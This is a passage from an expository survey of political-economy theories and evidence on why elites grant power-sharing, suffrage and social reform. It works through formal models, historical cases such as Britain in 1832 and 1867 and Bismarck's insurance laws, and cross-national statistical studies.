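In the 2000 model, the vote gives the poor control over taxes but does not make them better at fighting. Paine points out that many concessions do strengthen the opposition militarily. A 1979 agreement in Chad divided the presidency, vice-presidency and defence ministry among three warring parties. The new defence minister used his troops to attack the government and had won by 1982.

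In Paine's model, a ruler and an opposition divide an income of 1 in each period. When the opposition can revolt, the ruler can make a one-off payment or grant it a permanent share of power. The share guarantees the opposition some income in every later period but raises its chance of winning a revolt.

Suppose the opposition can revolt in 10 percent of periods and, if it has no share of power, would win half the time. Fighting destroys 20 percent of income for good, and the winner takes the rest. A revolt is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 per period to the opposition. One-off payments are worth at most 0.19, even if the ruler gives up all his income whenever the opposition can revolt, so he has to share power or fight.

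If any share of power would raise the opposition's chance of winning to 70 percent, it will demand a deal worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. This leaves the ruler with 0.44, which is more than the 0.40 he can expect from fighting now, so he shares power. If sharing power would raise that chance to 80 percent, a deal would leave him with only 0.36, so he refuses and accepts a revolt. Both sides would gain if the ruler could believe a promise by the opposition not to use its new strength, but he has no reason to.

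The table adds two cases in which the opposition can revolt more often. The opposition's income is its average per period, starting from its first chance to revolt.

| How often it can revolt | Chance of winning with a share of power | Ruler's response to a threat | Opposition's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | Always shares power | 0.56 |
| 10% | 80% | Refuses and faces a revolt | 0.40 |
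| 20% | 70% | Shares power 42% of the time | 0.47 |
| 40% | 70% | Makes one-off payments | 0.40 |

An opposition can therefore fail to get a power-sharing deal because power would make it too strong, or because it can already threaten the ruler so often that payments are enough. In the third case, it sometimes accepts a payment and waits, since a share of power later would be worth more than a revolt now. The ruler gambles that it will wait, much as the elite gambles in the corrected version of the 2000 model. The opposition revolts after about 71 percent of his refusals to share power.

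Paine and Andrew Little describe the difference in terms of an opposition's maximum threat and its average threat over time. Institutional reform is most likely when the maximum is high and the average is low. An opposition that raises only its average threat may get less power, but it does not necessarily end up poorer. In the example, including the wait for the first threat, the opposition that can revolt in 40 percent of periods expects 0.35 per period, compared with 0.29 for the one that can revolt in 10 percent.

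Russian evidence partly supports the prediction about frequency. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, found that peasants received less representation in new local governments in districts where unrest had been more frequent. Yet redistribution in the following years did not fit the theory that representation served to make promises believable. The authorities may have given peasants in restless districts fewer seats for another reason, such as fear of how they would use them.

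Other members of the elite can also affect what the opposition gets. In Paine's *Strategic Power Sharing* (2022), a ruler has no reason to share power with very weak or very strong challengers, because he is secure without doing so, but he may share it with those of intermediate strength. A strong popular movement can make a ruler safer if it frightens his elite rivals into supporting him, as Paine (2020) illustrates with Malaysia and South Africa in *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma*. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and tighten control when a coup is.

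The opposition must also consider whether the ruler will keep an agreement. In Powell's *Power sharing with weak institutions* (2024), the elite can try to undermine a deal. Where institutions are weak, agreements give the opposition more power, but if institutions are too weak, the two sides reach no agreement. Paine finds that a stronger opposition may be able to stop the ruler from taking back what he has granted. Its strength can also make attacking him more attractive.

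*Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) covers autocrats between 1946 and 2023. Those who shared more power through legislatures appear to have been more likely to lose office to coups and revolts. Sharing power may have strengthened their opponents, but rulers who were already in danger may also have been the most willing to share it.

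## Reasons to fund reform without a threat of revolt

Rich people may support reform even when they don't fear a revolt by the poor. They may want better public services, allies against their rivals, protection from the people who control the state, or more productive workers. These motives can lead to the same laws as fear of revolt.

Revolutions abroad help to tell the explanations apart. A revolution in a neighboring country may make an elite more worried about its own position, but it should not change how much the country's parties disagree or how badly its cities need clean water. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) bases a statistical test on this reasoning. The test is imperfect because a foreign revolution can also spread ideas about who deserves the vote. But the explanations also lead to different predictions about which members of the elite will support reform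 and what governments will do after it.

### Politicians who serve too few voters

In early nineteenth-century Britain, politicians won support largely by giving jobs and other favours to particular people. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that many members of the elite lost out under this system and could gain by widening the vote, because politicians who need more votes cannot win them all with favours.

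In a version of their simplest example, 100 people have one unit of money each, and 50 of them can vote. A sewer system would cost all 100 units and be worth 3 units to each person. If one party promises the sewers, its rival can promise to tax everyone and give slightly more than 3 units to each of 33 voters. The rival wins with about two-thirds of the vote, and the other 17 voters get nothing.

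If all 100 people can vote, the same promise still wins 33 votes, which is no longer a majority. Both parties therefore promise sewers, and everyone receives 3. The 33 favoured voters lose almost nothing, and the other 17 gain a great deal. An elite member who did not know which group they would be in would expect 2 units under the old system and 3 under the new one.

This works only if the public good is valuable, but not so valuable that politicians would provide it anyway. If the sewers were worth 1.5, a party could still buy 66 of the 100 votes. Widening the vote would only divide the same money among more people, and the average member of the elite would receive 1 instead of 2. If the sewers were worth more than 4, politicians would provide them even if only the original 50 could vote.

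In the full model, voters also have party loyalties. Parties direct favours to the people most likely to switch sides in return, and loyal voters get little or nothing. If these neglected voters make up more than half of the elite, a majority of the elite prefers a wider franchise. A party cannot satisfy them by promising more public goods, because it would lose more swing voters than it gained. The same problem can delay reform in parliament, since the voters who want reform are the hardest to win over. They have to care enough about its long-run benefits to abandon their usual party.

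In the model, a wider vote brings more spending on public goods, and British spending changed in this way. Lizzeri and Persico report that poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. The need was obvious, since life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones.

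Parliament also treated poor relief differently from other local services. In 1834, two years after widening its own electorate, it gave wealthier property owners up to six votes each in elections for the boards that managed relief. An elite trying to buy off the poor would have had little reason to reduce their say over the money spent on them. But the 1832 reform mainly enfranchised the middle classes, and an elite that feared them more than it feared the poor could have supported both measures.

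The spending figures are weaker evidence of motive. If Lizzeri and Persico are right about how politicians win elections, a wider vote would have shifted spending towards public goods even if Parliament had granted it out of fear of revolt. More redistribution also came later, as direct taxes rose after 1870 and transfers after the 1890s, and the legalisation of strikes after the 1867 reform probably raised wages. Their account fits the decades after 1832 better than the end of the century. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear may have contributed to reform, and claim only that reform can be explained without it.

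### Rivals within the elite

Members of an elite may also disagree about policy. In the model in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* (Llavador and Oxoby, 2004), capitalists want a tax to pay for railways, schools and other things that help industry. Landowners want no such tax, because they would pay it and gain nothing. Industrial workers want a higher tax than capitalists do, because it raises their wages. Farm workers want a lower tax than industrial workers do, or none. The party in power decides how much a worker must earn to vote.

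Suppose a society has 30 landowners, 40 capitalists, 60 industrial workers and 140 farm workers. If the capitalists' party is in power, it gives the vote to 30 industrial workers. They offset the 30 landowners, so the tax settles at the level a typical capitalist prefers. The party stops there because giving the vote to more industrial workers would push the tax above that level.

If the landowners' party is in power and farm workers also oppose the tax, the party gives everyone the vote. Landowners and farm workers then have 170 of the 270 votes and can keep the tax at zero. Extending the vote to fewer people would hurt the landowners, because industrial workers earn more than farm workers and would qualify first. Conservatives should therefore favour either a very narrow electorate or universal suffrage, while liberals should favour something in between. Who gets the vote should depend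 more on which party is in power than on how much unrest there is.

Germany is the best example of extending the vote for political advantage. Bismarck, the conservative Prussian leader, introduced universal male suffrage in 1867 and extended it to the new empire in 1871, before the working-class movement had consolidated. He expected peasants to vote as their landlords wished and outnumber the liberals. In Denmark, the Liberals took office in 1901 and then blocked an extension that would have given the vote to supporters of the Social Democrats. A party can also restrict the vote for its own advantage, as French conservatives did in 1850.

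Britain fits less well. Acemoglu and Robinson object to the idea that parties widened the vote to win elections, noting that the Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the 1868 election. The reform increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the counties, where Conservative support was strongest. Llavador and Oxoby reply that the parties in their theory want favourable policies, not votes for their own sake. This reply does not explain the 1867 reform, because a conservative party in their model would never choose a partial extension of the vote that mainly benefited the towns.

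Their account of economic growth is also doubtful. They expect universal suffrage introduced by conservatives to hold back industry, but German industry grew rapidly after 1871. They see Argentina's 1912 reform as a way for conservatives to keep power, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson explain it by the danger of a partial concession. If the reform was a conservative strategy, it soon failed, because the opposition Radicals won the presidency in 1916.

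Rich people without political power have another reason to support reform, because a government that can protect their property can also seize it. Ansell and Samuels argue in their 2014 book, *Inequality and democratization*, that democracy is more likely when rising groups have more to lose to seizure. Their earlier paper, *Inequality and Democratisation*, sets out the model, in which landowners control the state and tax a rising class of merchants and manufacturers for their own benefit.

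Suppose this rising class earns 100 and the landowners take 30 percent. Under a new regime it would still pay some tax, but would get services of equal value in return, so it would gain 30. If a revolt costs it 12, revolting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 40 percent. If its income doubles, the gain doubles too, and a 20 percent chance is enough. Its greater wealth also makes it more likely to win, so the landowners may give in without a fight.

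The elite in this model still fear a revolt, but by other rich people. The poor play no part in the basic version, because they have little for anyone to seize. The model therefore predicts that unequal ownership of land makes democracy less likely, because it strengthens the landowners, while unequal incomes make it more likely, because under autocracy they usually reflect new industrial fortunes. Boix, by contrast, expected any kind of inequality to discourage democracy, and Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book predicts that democracy is most likely at a middling level of inequality.

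Britain and China illustrate the difference. Ansell and Samuels give Britain, which democratised, a Gini coefficient of 0.51 in 1867, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (complete inequality). China, which did not democratise, had a coefficient of only 0.24 in 1880 because almost everyone was poor.

Their statistical results for 1850 to 1993 mostly agree. Moving from very low to very high income inequality made democratisation in a given year four to six times more likely, and a similar increase in rural inequality made it eight to twelve times less likely. Both estimates lost statistical significance in the strictest test, which controlled for differences between countries and between years. Industrial growth also brings workers together in cities, where they can organise more easily, so a link between income inequality and democracy does not show whether landowners feared the manufacturers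 or their workers.

Ansell and Samuels (2015), in *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, later found a similar difference in the collapse of democracies. Land inequality made collapse more likely, but income inequality did not. This is a problem for models in which the rich stage coups to escape redistribution, since both kinds of inequality should then make collapse more likely.

### Employers who gain from schools and insurance

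Factory owners may support a reform because it makes their workers more productive. Galor and Moav (2005), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that capitalists supported public schooling because industry increasingly needed skilled labour. If schooling raises an owner's profits from 100 to 108 and costs 5 in tax, the owner gains 3 whether or not the workers are restless. Owners also have a reason to prefer public schools to training workers themselves, because a worker trained by one firm can leave for another.

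Although mass education raises the owners' profits, it may later harm their families. An earlier version of *Das Human Kapital* (Galor and Moav, 2000) points out that it would eventually undermine the capitalists' social position. These owners were therefore helping to end the kind of position that an elite conceding out of fear is trying to protect.

If this explanation is right, support for schooling should be strongest where industry needs skilled workers, even if those places are peaceful. Galor and Moav find evidence for their theory in the votes on England's education reform of 1902. But votes in parliament may not reflect what capitalists wanted. As Acemoglu and Robinson note, working-class voters had been the majority in every urban constituency since the 1867 reform. A member for an industrial town might have supported schools to please workers rather than their employers.

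Employers may also support social insurance to shift some of their costs to other firms. In *The Politics of Social Risk*, Isabela Mares (2003) argues that a firm's view of insurance depends on how exposed its workers are to risks such as accidents and unemployment. Suppose a mine and a bank have equal payrolls, and accidents cost the mine 9 percent of its payroll and the bank 1 percent. A national scheme that charges each 5 percent would save the mine 4 percent of its payroll and cost the bank an extra 4 percent. The mine should support the scheme and the bank should oppose it, even though a revolution might ruin both.

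Peter Swenson (2002) describes a related motive in *Capitalists against Markets*, a study of the United States and Sweden. An employer who already pays high wages or provides pensions gains when a law makes cheaper competitors do the same. Hanauer's argument that the law should raise wages at all retailers at once appeals to a similar interest.

Critics doubt that employers wanted these laws as much as their public support suggested. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson (2002) argue that the Depression had weakened American business by the time Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. Some employers may have accepted the law only because they expected something worse. Walter Korpi (2006) distinguishes employers who promote a reform from those who merely consent to it, and thinks promoters were rare.

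An employer who consents to reform under pressure may fear unrest, or at least angry voters. When employers began to support reform is a clue to their motives. An employer who campaigned for insurance before it was likely to become law probably wanted it, while one who came round in the final months may have been trying to limit the damage.

### Why any one rich person would pay

In most of these explanations, members of the elite only have to vote for reform or support a party that proposes it. It is harder to explain why they would pay for reform themselves.

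Suppose an elite owns $10 trillion and would lose all of it in a revolution, and that a $2 billion gift to a reform campaign would reduce the chance of revolution by 0.1 percentage points. The gift is worth $10 billion to the elite as a group, five times its cost. But a member who owns 1 percent of the wealth and makes the gift alone would pay $2 billion for a gain of $100 million.

| Donor's share of elite wealth | Wealth at risk | Gain from the lower risk | Result after paying $2 billion |
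|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.01 billion | −$1.99 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $0.1 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| 5% | $500 billion | $0.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 20% | $2 trillion | $2 billion | 0 |
| 100% | $10 trillion | $10 billion | +$8 billion |

The gift pays for itself only if the donor owns more than 20 percent of the elite's wealth. Risk aversion lowers the threshold to about 10 percent under the square-root utility used earlier, but that is still $1 trillion. Everyone else does better by waiting for another person to give, even if they are certain the campaign would work.

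A smaller gift is no better a deal for the giver if its effect shrinks in proportion. An owner of 1 percent still gets back 5 cents for every dollar, and would profit only if each dollar were worth more than $100 to the group. Projects with returns that high may exist at the start of a campaign, when a small grant can pay for its first staff. Fear of revolt could therefore explain some small early gifts more easily than large later ones.

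The rich can also leave others to pay for resisting reform, but they often have less reason to. Suppose a proposed tax would cost one billionaire $1 billion, and $50 million of advertising would reduce its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The advertising is worth $100 million to the billionaire alone. A tax on a few large fortunes concentrates the loss on people who can each afford to fight it, while the danger of revolution is spread across the whole elite. A rich person might therefore pay to defeat a tax but leave others to pay for preventing a revolution, even if preventing the revolution would help the rich more as a group.

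### How giving can become worthwhile

One solution is for a few people to own most of what is at risk. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a shared benefit to pay for all of it. Few people own 20 percent of a country's elite wealth, but one family may own most of the land in a district.

Concentrated ownership also makes it easier to reach an agreement. Suppose 20 people each own 5 percent of the $10 trillion and agree to give $100 million each. If one of them drops out and the others still pay, that person saves $100 million and loses only about $25 million through the higher risk of revolution. But if they agree that nobody pays unless everyone does, dropping out costs that person $500 million. An all-or-nothing pledge can therefore make giving worthwhile, provided the others would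 really cancel their gifts.

A government can solve the problem by making everyone contribute. If it raises the $2 billion through a tax on elite wealth, someone who owns 1 percent of that wealth pays $20 million and gains $100 million. That person can sensibly refuse to give voluntarily and still vote for the tax. A billionaire who asks for higher taxes on the rich but doesn't voluntarily pay extra is therefore not necessarily a hypocrite.

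Somebody still has to campaign for the tax, and the rich can free ride on that campaign too. This problem doesn't arise if the government already acts in the collective interest of capital owners, as some models of automation assume.

Donors may also gain a reputation for generosity, a benefit they don't share with other rich people. It can attract customers and employees, improve relations with politicians, or win admiration from other rich people. For the owner of 1 percent, these benefits would have to be worth $1.9 billion to justify the gift in the example, so reputation explains modest gifts more easily than enormous ones. The desire for a good reputation should also lead donors to choose visible gifts and popular causes, even if other projects would do more to prevent a revolt. An anonymous gift is evidence against this motive.

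Some donors care about other people. The owner of 1 percent would break even on the $2 billion gift if they minded each dollar lost by the rest of the elite as much as losing about 19 cents of their own. Concern for the poor could also make the gift worthwhile, even if the gift didn't change the chance of revolution.

Concern for others does not remove the temptation to free ride, however. A person who cares only about whether a reform succeeds can keep their money if somebody else pays for it. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, James Andreoni (1990) argued that people also get satisfaction from giving itself, which he called a "warm glow". Donors cannot get this satisfaction from someone else's gift, so they have a reason to contribute even when others would pay.

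Taxes can help separate the two motives. Suppose a donor gives $10 million a year to legal aid, and the government then taxes them an extra $4 million and spends it on the same service. A donor who cares only about how much legal aid people receive would cut their gift to $6 million. One who enjoys giving would cut it by less, because paying a tax is less satisfying than making a gift.

Donors who give out of fear should also be more likely than those who enjoy giving to move their money when a campaign fails to reduce the risk of revolt. They might switch to a more effective campaign or pay for security guards instead. Donors who enjoy giving have less reason to check whether a campaign reduces that risk.

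## Case histories of reform under pressure

Historians can establish when a reform came, what reasons leaders gave for it and which alternatives they rejected. The rejected alternatives are often the best evidence of motive. If a cabinet discussed sending in troops and decided it could not rely on them, that is stronger evidence of fear than a reform passed some months after a riot. But archives cannot show what the cabinet would have done without the riot.

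Ministers may warn of revolt to win votes, so a reason given in a speech is more believable if the minister also gave it in private or acted on it before it was useful to him. Even then, it is evidence of only one person's motives, and most reforms need other people's consent too.

### Britain in 1832 and 1867

Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the 1832 Reform Act, as saying that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow" and wanted to prevent a revolution. Grey had to get his bill through a House of Lords whose members controlled many seats in the Commons and stood to lose them. A warning about revolution might have persuaded them, as might his assurance in November 1831 that the bill would end hopes of universal suffrage.

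Grey had also supported reform long before the unrest. In a debate recorded in Hansard as *Parliamentary Reform Bill for England*, he reminded the Lords that he had voted for shorter parliaments in 1786 and had twice proposed reforms. Fear therefore explains why Parliament accepted reform in 1832 better than it explains why Grey proposed it.

Parliament had reason to be afraid after the Luddite riots, the Peterloo massacre, the Swing riots of 1830 and the revolution that overthrew the French king in July 1830. Economists have since used the Swing riots as a natural experiment. The Reform Bill gave the vote to townsmen who occupied a house worth £10 a year, a clause that the prime minister, Lord Grey, would not give up, according to Hansard. He refused universal suffrage, annual parliaments and the secret ballot. The patrons of small boroughs lost most directly, since 56 boroughs lost both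 their MPs and the patrons received no compensation.

In May 1832, Grey resigned because the king would not create enough new peers to pass the Reform Bill. The Duke of Wellington, who opposed the bill, tried to form a government amid mass protests. The Peel Web's *Earl Grey and parliamentary reform* reports that by 15 May he had clearly failed and nobody else was willing to try. Grey returned, and the Lords let the bill through. The episode shows that opponents of reform could not form a government, but not whether the army could have held the country for them.

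According to an account on The Peel Web, Grey's ministers had hoped to satisfy the middle classes while preserving the power of the aristocracy. After the victory, they feared that the agitation would produce a radical House of Commons and a second, much wider reform, but the next Reform Act came 35 years later.

Historians disagree about how far the Act was a response to pressure. Moore (1966), in *Concession or Cure*, challenged the traditional view. Later historians have mostly rejected his account of what Grey's party, the Whigs, intended, but the idea that the Act was a cure has survived. Hilton, in a review of Antonia Fraser's *Perilous Question*, describes a political system that had lost legitimacy, and fast-growing towns with almost no police or social institutions. He includes fear of revolution among the reasons for repairing the system, so the Act could have been both a concession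 and a cure. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) also finds that some MPs supported the bill because it suited them politically.

Britain's reform attempts in the 1850s and 1867 allow a rough comparison of Parliament's response with and without unrest. Lord John Russell proposed several reforms in the 1850s, warning that radicalism would revive, but the Commons saw no need for them. In 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, Parliament passed an Act that increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, though it still excluded women and most farm labourers. The wealthy lost little at first, because their losses depended on what the new voters would later demand. The comparison is imperfect because Lord Palmerston, the prime minister who had done most to block reform, had died in 1865.

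In May 1867, the Reform League defied a government ban on meeting in Hyde Park, and the government backed down. Less than two weeks later, Benjamin Disraeli, who was managing the reform bill, accepted an amendment that gave the vote to far more people. Historians disagree about why. The order of events fits both Royden Harrison's view that the agitation was decisive and Maurice Cowling's argument that Disraeli was mainly trying to outmanoeuvre his Liberal rival, William Gladstone, and stay in office.

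### Bismarck's insurance laws

Bismarck used repression and concession together. After two attempts on the emperor's life in 1878, he persuaded the German parliament, the Reichstag, to ban socialist organisations, meetings and newspapers, although the Social Democrats had organised neither attack. Socialists could still stand for election. Bismarck then introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability pensions in 1889.

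The elite paid for only part of Bismarck's social insurance. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions for sickness insurance and half of those for pensions, which the state also subsidised. Employers paid the full cost only of accident insurance. Bismarck also refused to limit working hours for adult men, and he never let the Reichstag choose ministers.

Bismarck told the Reichstag in November 1884 that the modest progress in social reform would not have happened if people had not feared the Social Democrats. He was speaking to deputies whose fear of socialism made them more likely to vote for his laws, so the remark may not reveal his own motives. Theodor Lohmann, an official who drafted much of the legislation, wrote in a private letter of 1883 that Bismarck cared little about accident insurance itself and wanted to create occupational associations that might one day replace the Reichstag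 or share its power. Lohmann was falling out with Bismarck at the time, so his account is not neutral either. Some historians give more weight to industrialists, who wanted to escape lawsuits under an 1871 law on workplace accidents.

The election results suggest that insurance did not win workers away from socialism. The Social Democrats' share of the vote fell from 9.1 percent in 1877 to 6.1 percent in 1881, when the ban was in force but no insurance law had passed. It rose to 19.7 percent by early 1890, after all three laws had passed. Insurance may still have made a revolt less likely, since a worker with a pension to lose can vote for a radical party without wanting to risk a revolution.

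Germany also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model poorly. They treat the German welfare state as a transfer that the elite could stop, but they also list social security entitlements among possible commitment devices, and German workers who had paid contributions had a strong claim to their benefits.

### Land reform in Taiwan and South Korea

China's Nationalist government began land reform on Taiwan in 1949, while it was losing the mainland to the Communists. Ch'en Ch'eng, the island's governor, later explained that the villages were showing "marked signs of unrest and instability" and that the Communists might take advantage. The government capped rents at 37.5 percent of the main crop, sold public land to farmers, and in 1953 made landlords sell most of what they owned above about three hectares. Acemoglu and Robinson report that the reforms redistributed 24.6 percent of the land.

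The government gave up no political power and kept Taiwan under martial law until 1987. Its leaders also lost little property, because most of them had come from the mainland and owned no farmland on the island. The losses fell on Taiwanese landlords, who received bonds and shares in state companies for their land, at prices the government set. They were in no position to resist, since troops had killed thousands of people while crushing an uprising in 1947.

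The Nationalists were therefore using other people's land to placate the peasants. Even without rural unrest, they had a selfish reason to redistribute it, because doing so weakened families who might have become rivals. Their record on the mainland supports this reading. A 1930 law had set the same limit on rents there, but the Nationalists hardly enforced it, even though they were fighting a Communist insurgency. Many of their supporters on the mainland were landlords.

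South Korea is a better test of whether owners will give up their own land, because landlords had many allies in the assembly that passed the 1949 reform. They could see what they might lose in a revolution, since North Korea had taken landlords' estates without compensation in 1946 and left-wing rebellions broke out in the South in 1948. The law limited holdings to about three hectares and paid owners in bonds worth one and a half times the annual harvest. Inflation during the Korean War then destroyed most of the bonds' value, so the landlords gave up more than they had agreed to.

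Fear of communism was one of several pressures for land reform in South Korea. American officials, who governed the South until 1948, had already sold farmland confiscated from Japanese owners to the tenants who worked it. President Syngman Rhee also had an interest in weakening the landlords' party, which opposed him. Historians disagree about how much each pressure contributed.

### Concessions that did not save the rulers

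Acemoglu and Robinson cite Iran in 1978 and Russia in 1917 as cases where partial concessions seem to have backfired. In both cases, the opposition was already strong when the largest concessions came, so the effect of the concessions is hard to isolate.

As protests spread through Iran in 1978, the Shah alternated between concession and force. In August he appointed a prime minister who closed casinos to please the clergy and promised free elections. In September troops fired on a crowd in Tehran. In November the Shah installed a military government, but said on television that he had heard the voice of the people's revolution. He also had some of his own former officials arrested, even though they had served the regime loyally. He kept control of the army until he left the country in January 1979.

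Strikes had already cut oil production in October, before the Shah's television speech. The speech may have made him look weak, but it could have been more a result of his weakness than a cause of it. Some historians think he conceded too much, others that he conceded too late. A third view is that his inconsistency angered his opponents without frightening them. The sociologist Charles Kurzman argued that Iranians joined the protests once they believed enough others would. If so, even a well-informed ruler could hardly have predicted how many people a given concession would satisfy.

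Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had shown before 1917 that his concessions were unreliable. He granted an elected parliament, the Duma, during the revolution of 1905, but changed the electoral law in 1907 to reduce the representation of peasants and workers. In 1915 he refused the Duma's request for a government that had its confidence. When strikes and a mutiny broke out in Petrograd in early 1917, he first ordered troops to restore order. He agreed to a government responsible to the Duma only after he had lost control of the capital, and he abdicated within a day. Because this concession came so late, it does not show what an earlier one would have achieved. Russia's emancipation of the serfs in 1861, by contrast, came well before any revolution.

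Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of Alexander Kerensky's government, which took office months after the tsar had fallen and so cannot explain why he fell. The Provisional Government, which Kerensky came to lead, had granted civil liberties and promised an elected assembly. But it stayed in the war and delayed land reform, refusing what soldiers and peasants most wanted. Peasants began seizing land without waiting for a law. The Bolsheviks may have won because the government conceded too little, not because its concessions made it look weak.

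### Studies that code many cases

Historians tend to write about the most dramatic reforms, so a handful of cases may give a misleading picture. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) coded every transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two standard datasets, which list 65 and 57 cases. They attributed a transition to distributive conflict if poorer groups, or organisations representing them, threatened the rulers with demands that were at least partly about redistribution, and if the rising cost of repression appeared to have made the rulers compromise or leave.

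By this standard, distributive conflict played a part in 55.4 percent of transitions in the first dataset and 57.9 percent in the second. Haggard and Kaufman admit that their rules were generous. In Niger, for example, the protesters were mainly civil servants and students rather than the poor. Without the ambiguous cases, the first figure falls to 29.2 percent. Haggard and Kaufman put the second at about 31 percent, although their counts imply 35 percent.

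Haggard and Kaufman's rules were strict in one respect, since they counted a potential threat only if there had recently been mass protests for democracy. An elite that reformed early enough to prevent protest would therefore look the same as one that faced no threat.

They also found several routes to democracy that did not depend on pressure from below. Democracy followed a US invasion in Panama in 1989 and a struggle between rival elite factions in Paraguay. Turkey's generals crushed left-wing and right-wing groups before allowing elections in 1983, and designed the new institutions to keep a veto for themselves. *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo 2016) later extended the coding to 2008 and explained each coding decision.

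Treisman's *Democracy by mistake* (2020), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences discusses, covers a much longer period. Treisman began with 316 episodes that met at least one of eight definitions of democratisation, and dropped 46 that matched no identifiable reform. For each of the others, he judged how well the historical evidence fitted five theories of deliberate reform, and accepted a theory if it "probably" or "very probably" applied.

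For a case to fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the protesters had to want redistribution, and the rulers had to bring the poor into politics. Redistribution then had to increase, the protests had to subside, and the rich had to be unable to reverse the reform soon afterwards. Treisman thought only South Africa in 1994 fitted "very probably". Estimates of how often fear of revolt matters fall sharply as the conditions become stricter.

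| What the evidence had to show | Study | Share of transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Popular mobilisation before the reform | Treisman | 75–84% |
| Redistributive pressure, and rulers who gave way as repression became costlier | Haggard and Kaufman | 55–58% |
| The same, without ambiguous cases | Haggard and Kaufman | 29–35% |
| All the main elements of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory | Treisman | 4–6% |

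The lowest figure probably understates the role of fear. An elite may grant the vote to prevent a revolution and later block redistribution through lobbying, and the case would then count against the theory in Treisman's tests. The explanations can also overlap, and Treisman judged that Britain's 1884 reform probably fitted both fear of unrest and party competition.

On average across the eight definitions, 29 percent of cases fitted at least one of the five theories. But many of these rulers negotiated reform only after an earlier blunder had weakened them. Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, lost a referendum he had expected to win, then bargained for protections for the army. Treisman therefore also counted all cases with a significant mistake as a separate group, which made up 74 percent of democratisations. Another 23 percent were deliberate, and in the remaining 3 percent the rulers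 fell without making any clear mistake. Treisman's example in the magazine *Asterisk* is an Ecuadorian president who was forced out by mass protests during the Depression and could have done little to save himself.

Rulers erred by conceding too much, or to the wrong people, in 10 percent of cases, and by refusing concessions that would probably have helped them in 13 percent. Violence that strengthened the opposition contributed to 22 percent of cases, and too little repression or surveillance contributed to 12 percent. The sample leaves out every ruler who used repression and survived, so these figures do not show that repression is the riskier choice.

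A second coder checked 14 of the cases using the same sources and also counted 12 democratisations by mistake. This suggests that Treisman applied his rules consistently, but hindsight remains a problem. Once a ruler has fallen, it is easy to find something he should have done differently, and many rulers who kept power would probably look just as careless. Treisman says he makes no general causal claims.

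### Mistaken beliefs and poor reasoning

Treisman calls an action a mistake if another feasible action had a better expected result, given the true probabilities. In the earlier comparison of concession and repression, an elite that thinks repression leaves a 3 percent chance of revolution should repress, but if the true chance is 5 percent, it would have done better to concede. Treisman would call repression a mistake in that case, even though the elite chose rationally given what it believed.

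Such errors challenge only the assumption that elites are well informed. Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because he was sure Britain would not fight. If he had good grounds for that belief, he was misinformed rather than irrational. Dictators are especially likely to lack good information, because people who fear them hide their opinions.

Other errors are harder to excuse. In 1848 the French king, Louis-Philippe, rejected a plea from the politician Adolphe Thiers to add 50,000 or 100,000 voters to the electorate, saying he could not part with his majority. Tocqueville had also warned of growing popular anger and suggested concessions. Louis-Philippe lost his throne in the revolution that followed. A ruler who ignores such warnings, or who trusts flattering polls when he knows people are afraid to answer honestly, has poor judgement as well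 as poor information.

Both kinds of ruler may have acted out of self-interest, but self-interest is a poor guide to what a particular elite will do unless one also knows what that elite believes.

Rulers who were only badly informed should overestimate the danger of revolt about as often as they underestimate it, while overconfident rulers should mostly underestimate it. Treisman's sample cannot show which explanation is right, because it includes only countries that democratised. A dictator who overestimated the threat, paid for more police than he needed and stayed in power would not appear in the data.

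## Statistical studies of unrest and reform

Treisman's sample cannot show whether unrest makes reform more likely. To find out, researchers also have to look at years without reform and places without riots.

A simple comparison of unrest and reform can mislead, because the same event may cause both. A bad harvest can start riots and also persuade a government that its policies have failed. Several economists have therefore looked for unrest whose cause has no other obvious connection to reform, such as a revolution in another country or a riot that spread along a road.

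### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

In March 1848, the Danish king saw revolution spreading across central Europe and promised reform to the crowd outside his palace before any fighting began in Denmark. Aidt and Jensen asked whether European governments generally extended the vote after revolutions elsewhere.

One study counted 42 revolutionary events between 1820 and 1938 and treated 16 of them as major. In each, at least two armed groups with substantial public support controlled important parts of the state for a month or more. The study left out coups and civil wars. For each country and year, it added up the major events elsewhere, in some versions giving more weight to those in nearby countries or countries with related languages.

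In 12 western European countries, each additional revolution abroad was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75 percent. A 5 percent chance of reform, for example, would have risen to about 8.4 percent, so most governments would still not have passed one.

Aidt and Jensen also report a long-run effect of about 30 percentage points, which is the increase their equation predicts if there is one more revolution every year. The effect of a single revolution is largest at the start and then fades by 6 or 7 percent a year.

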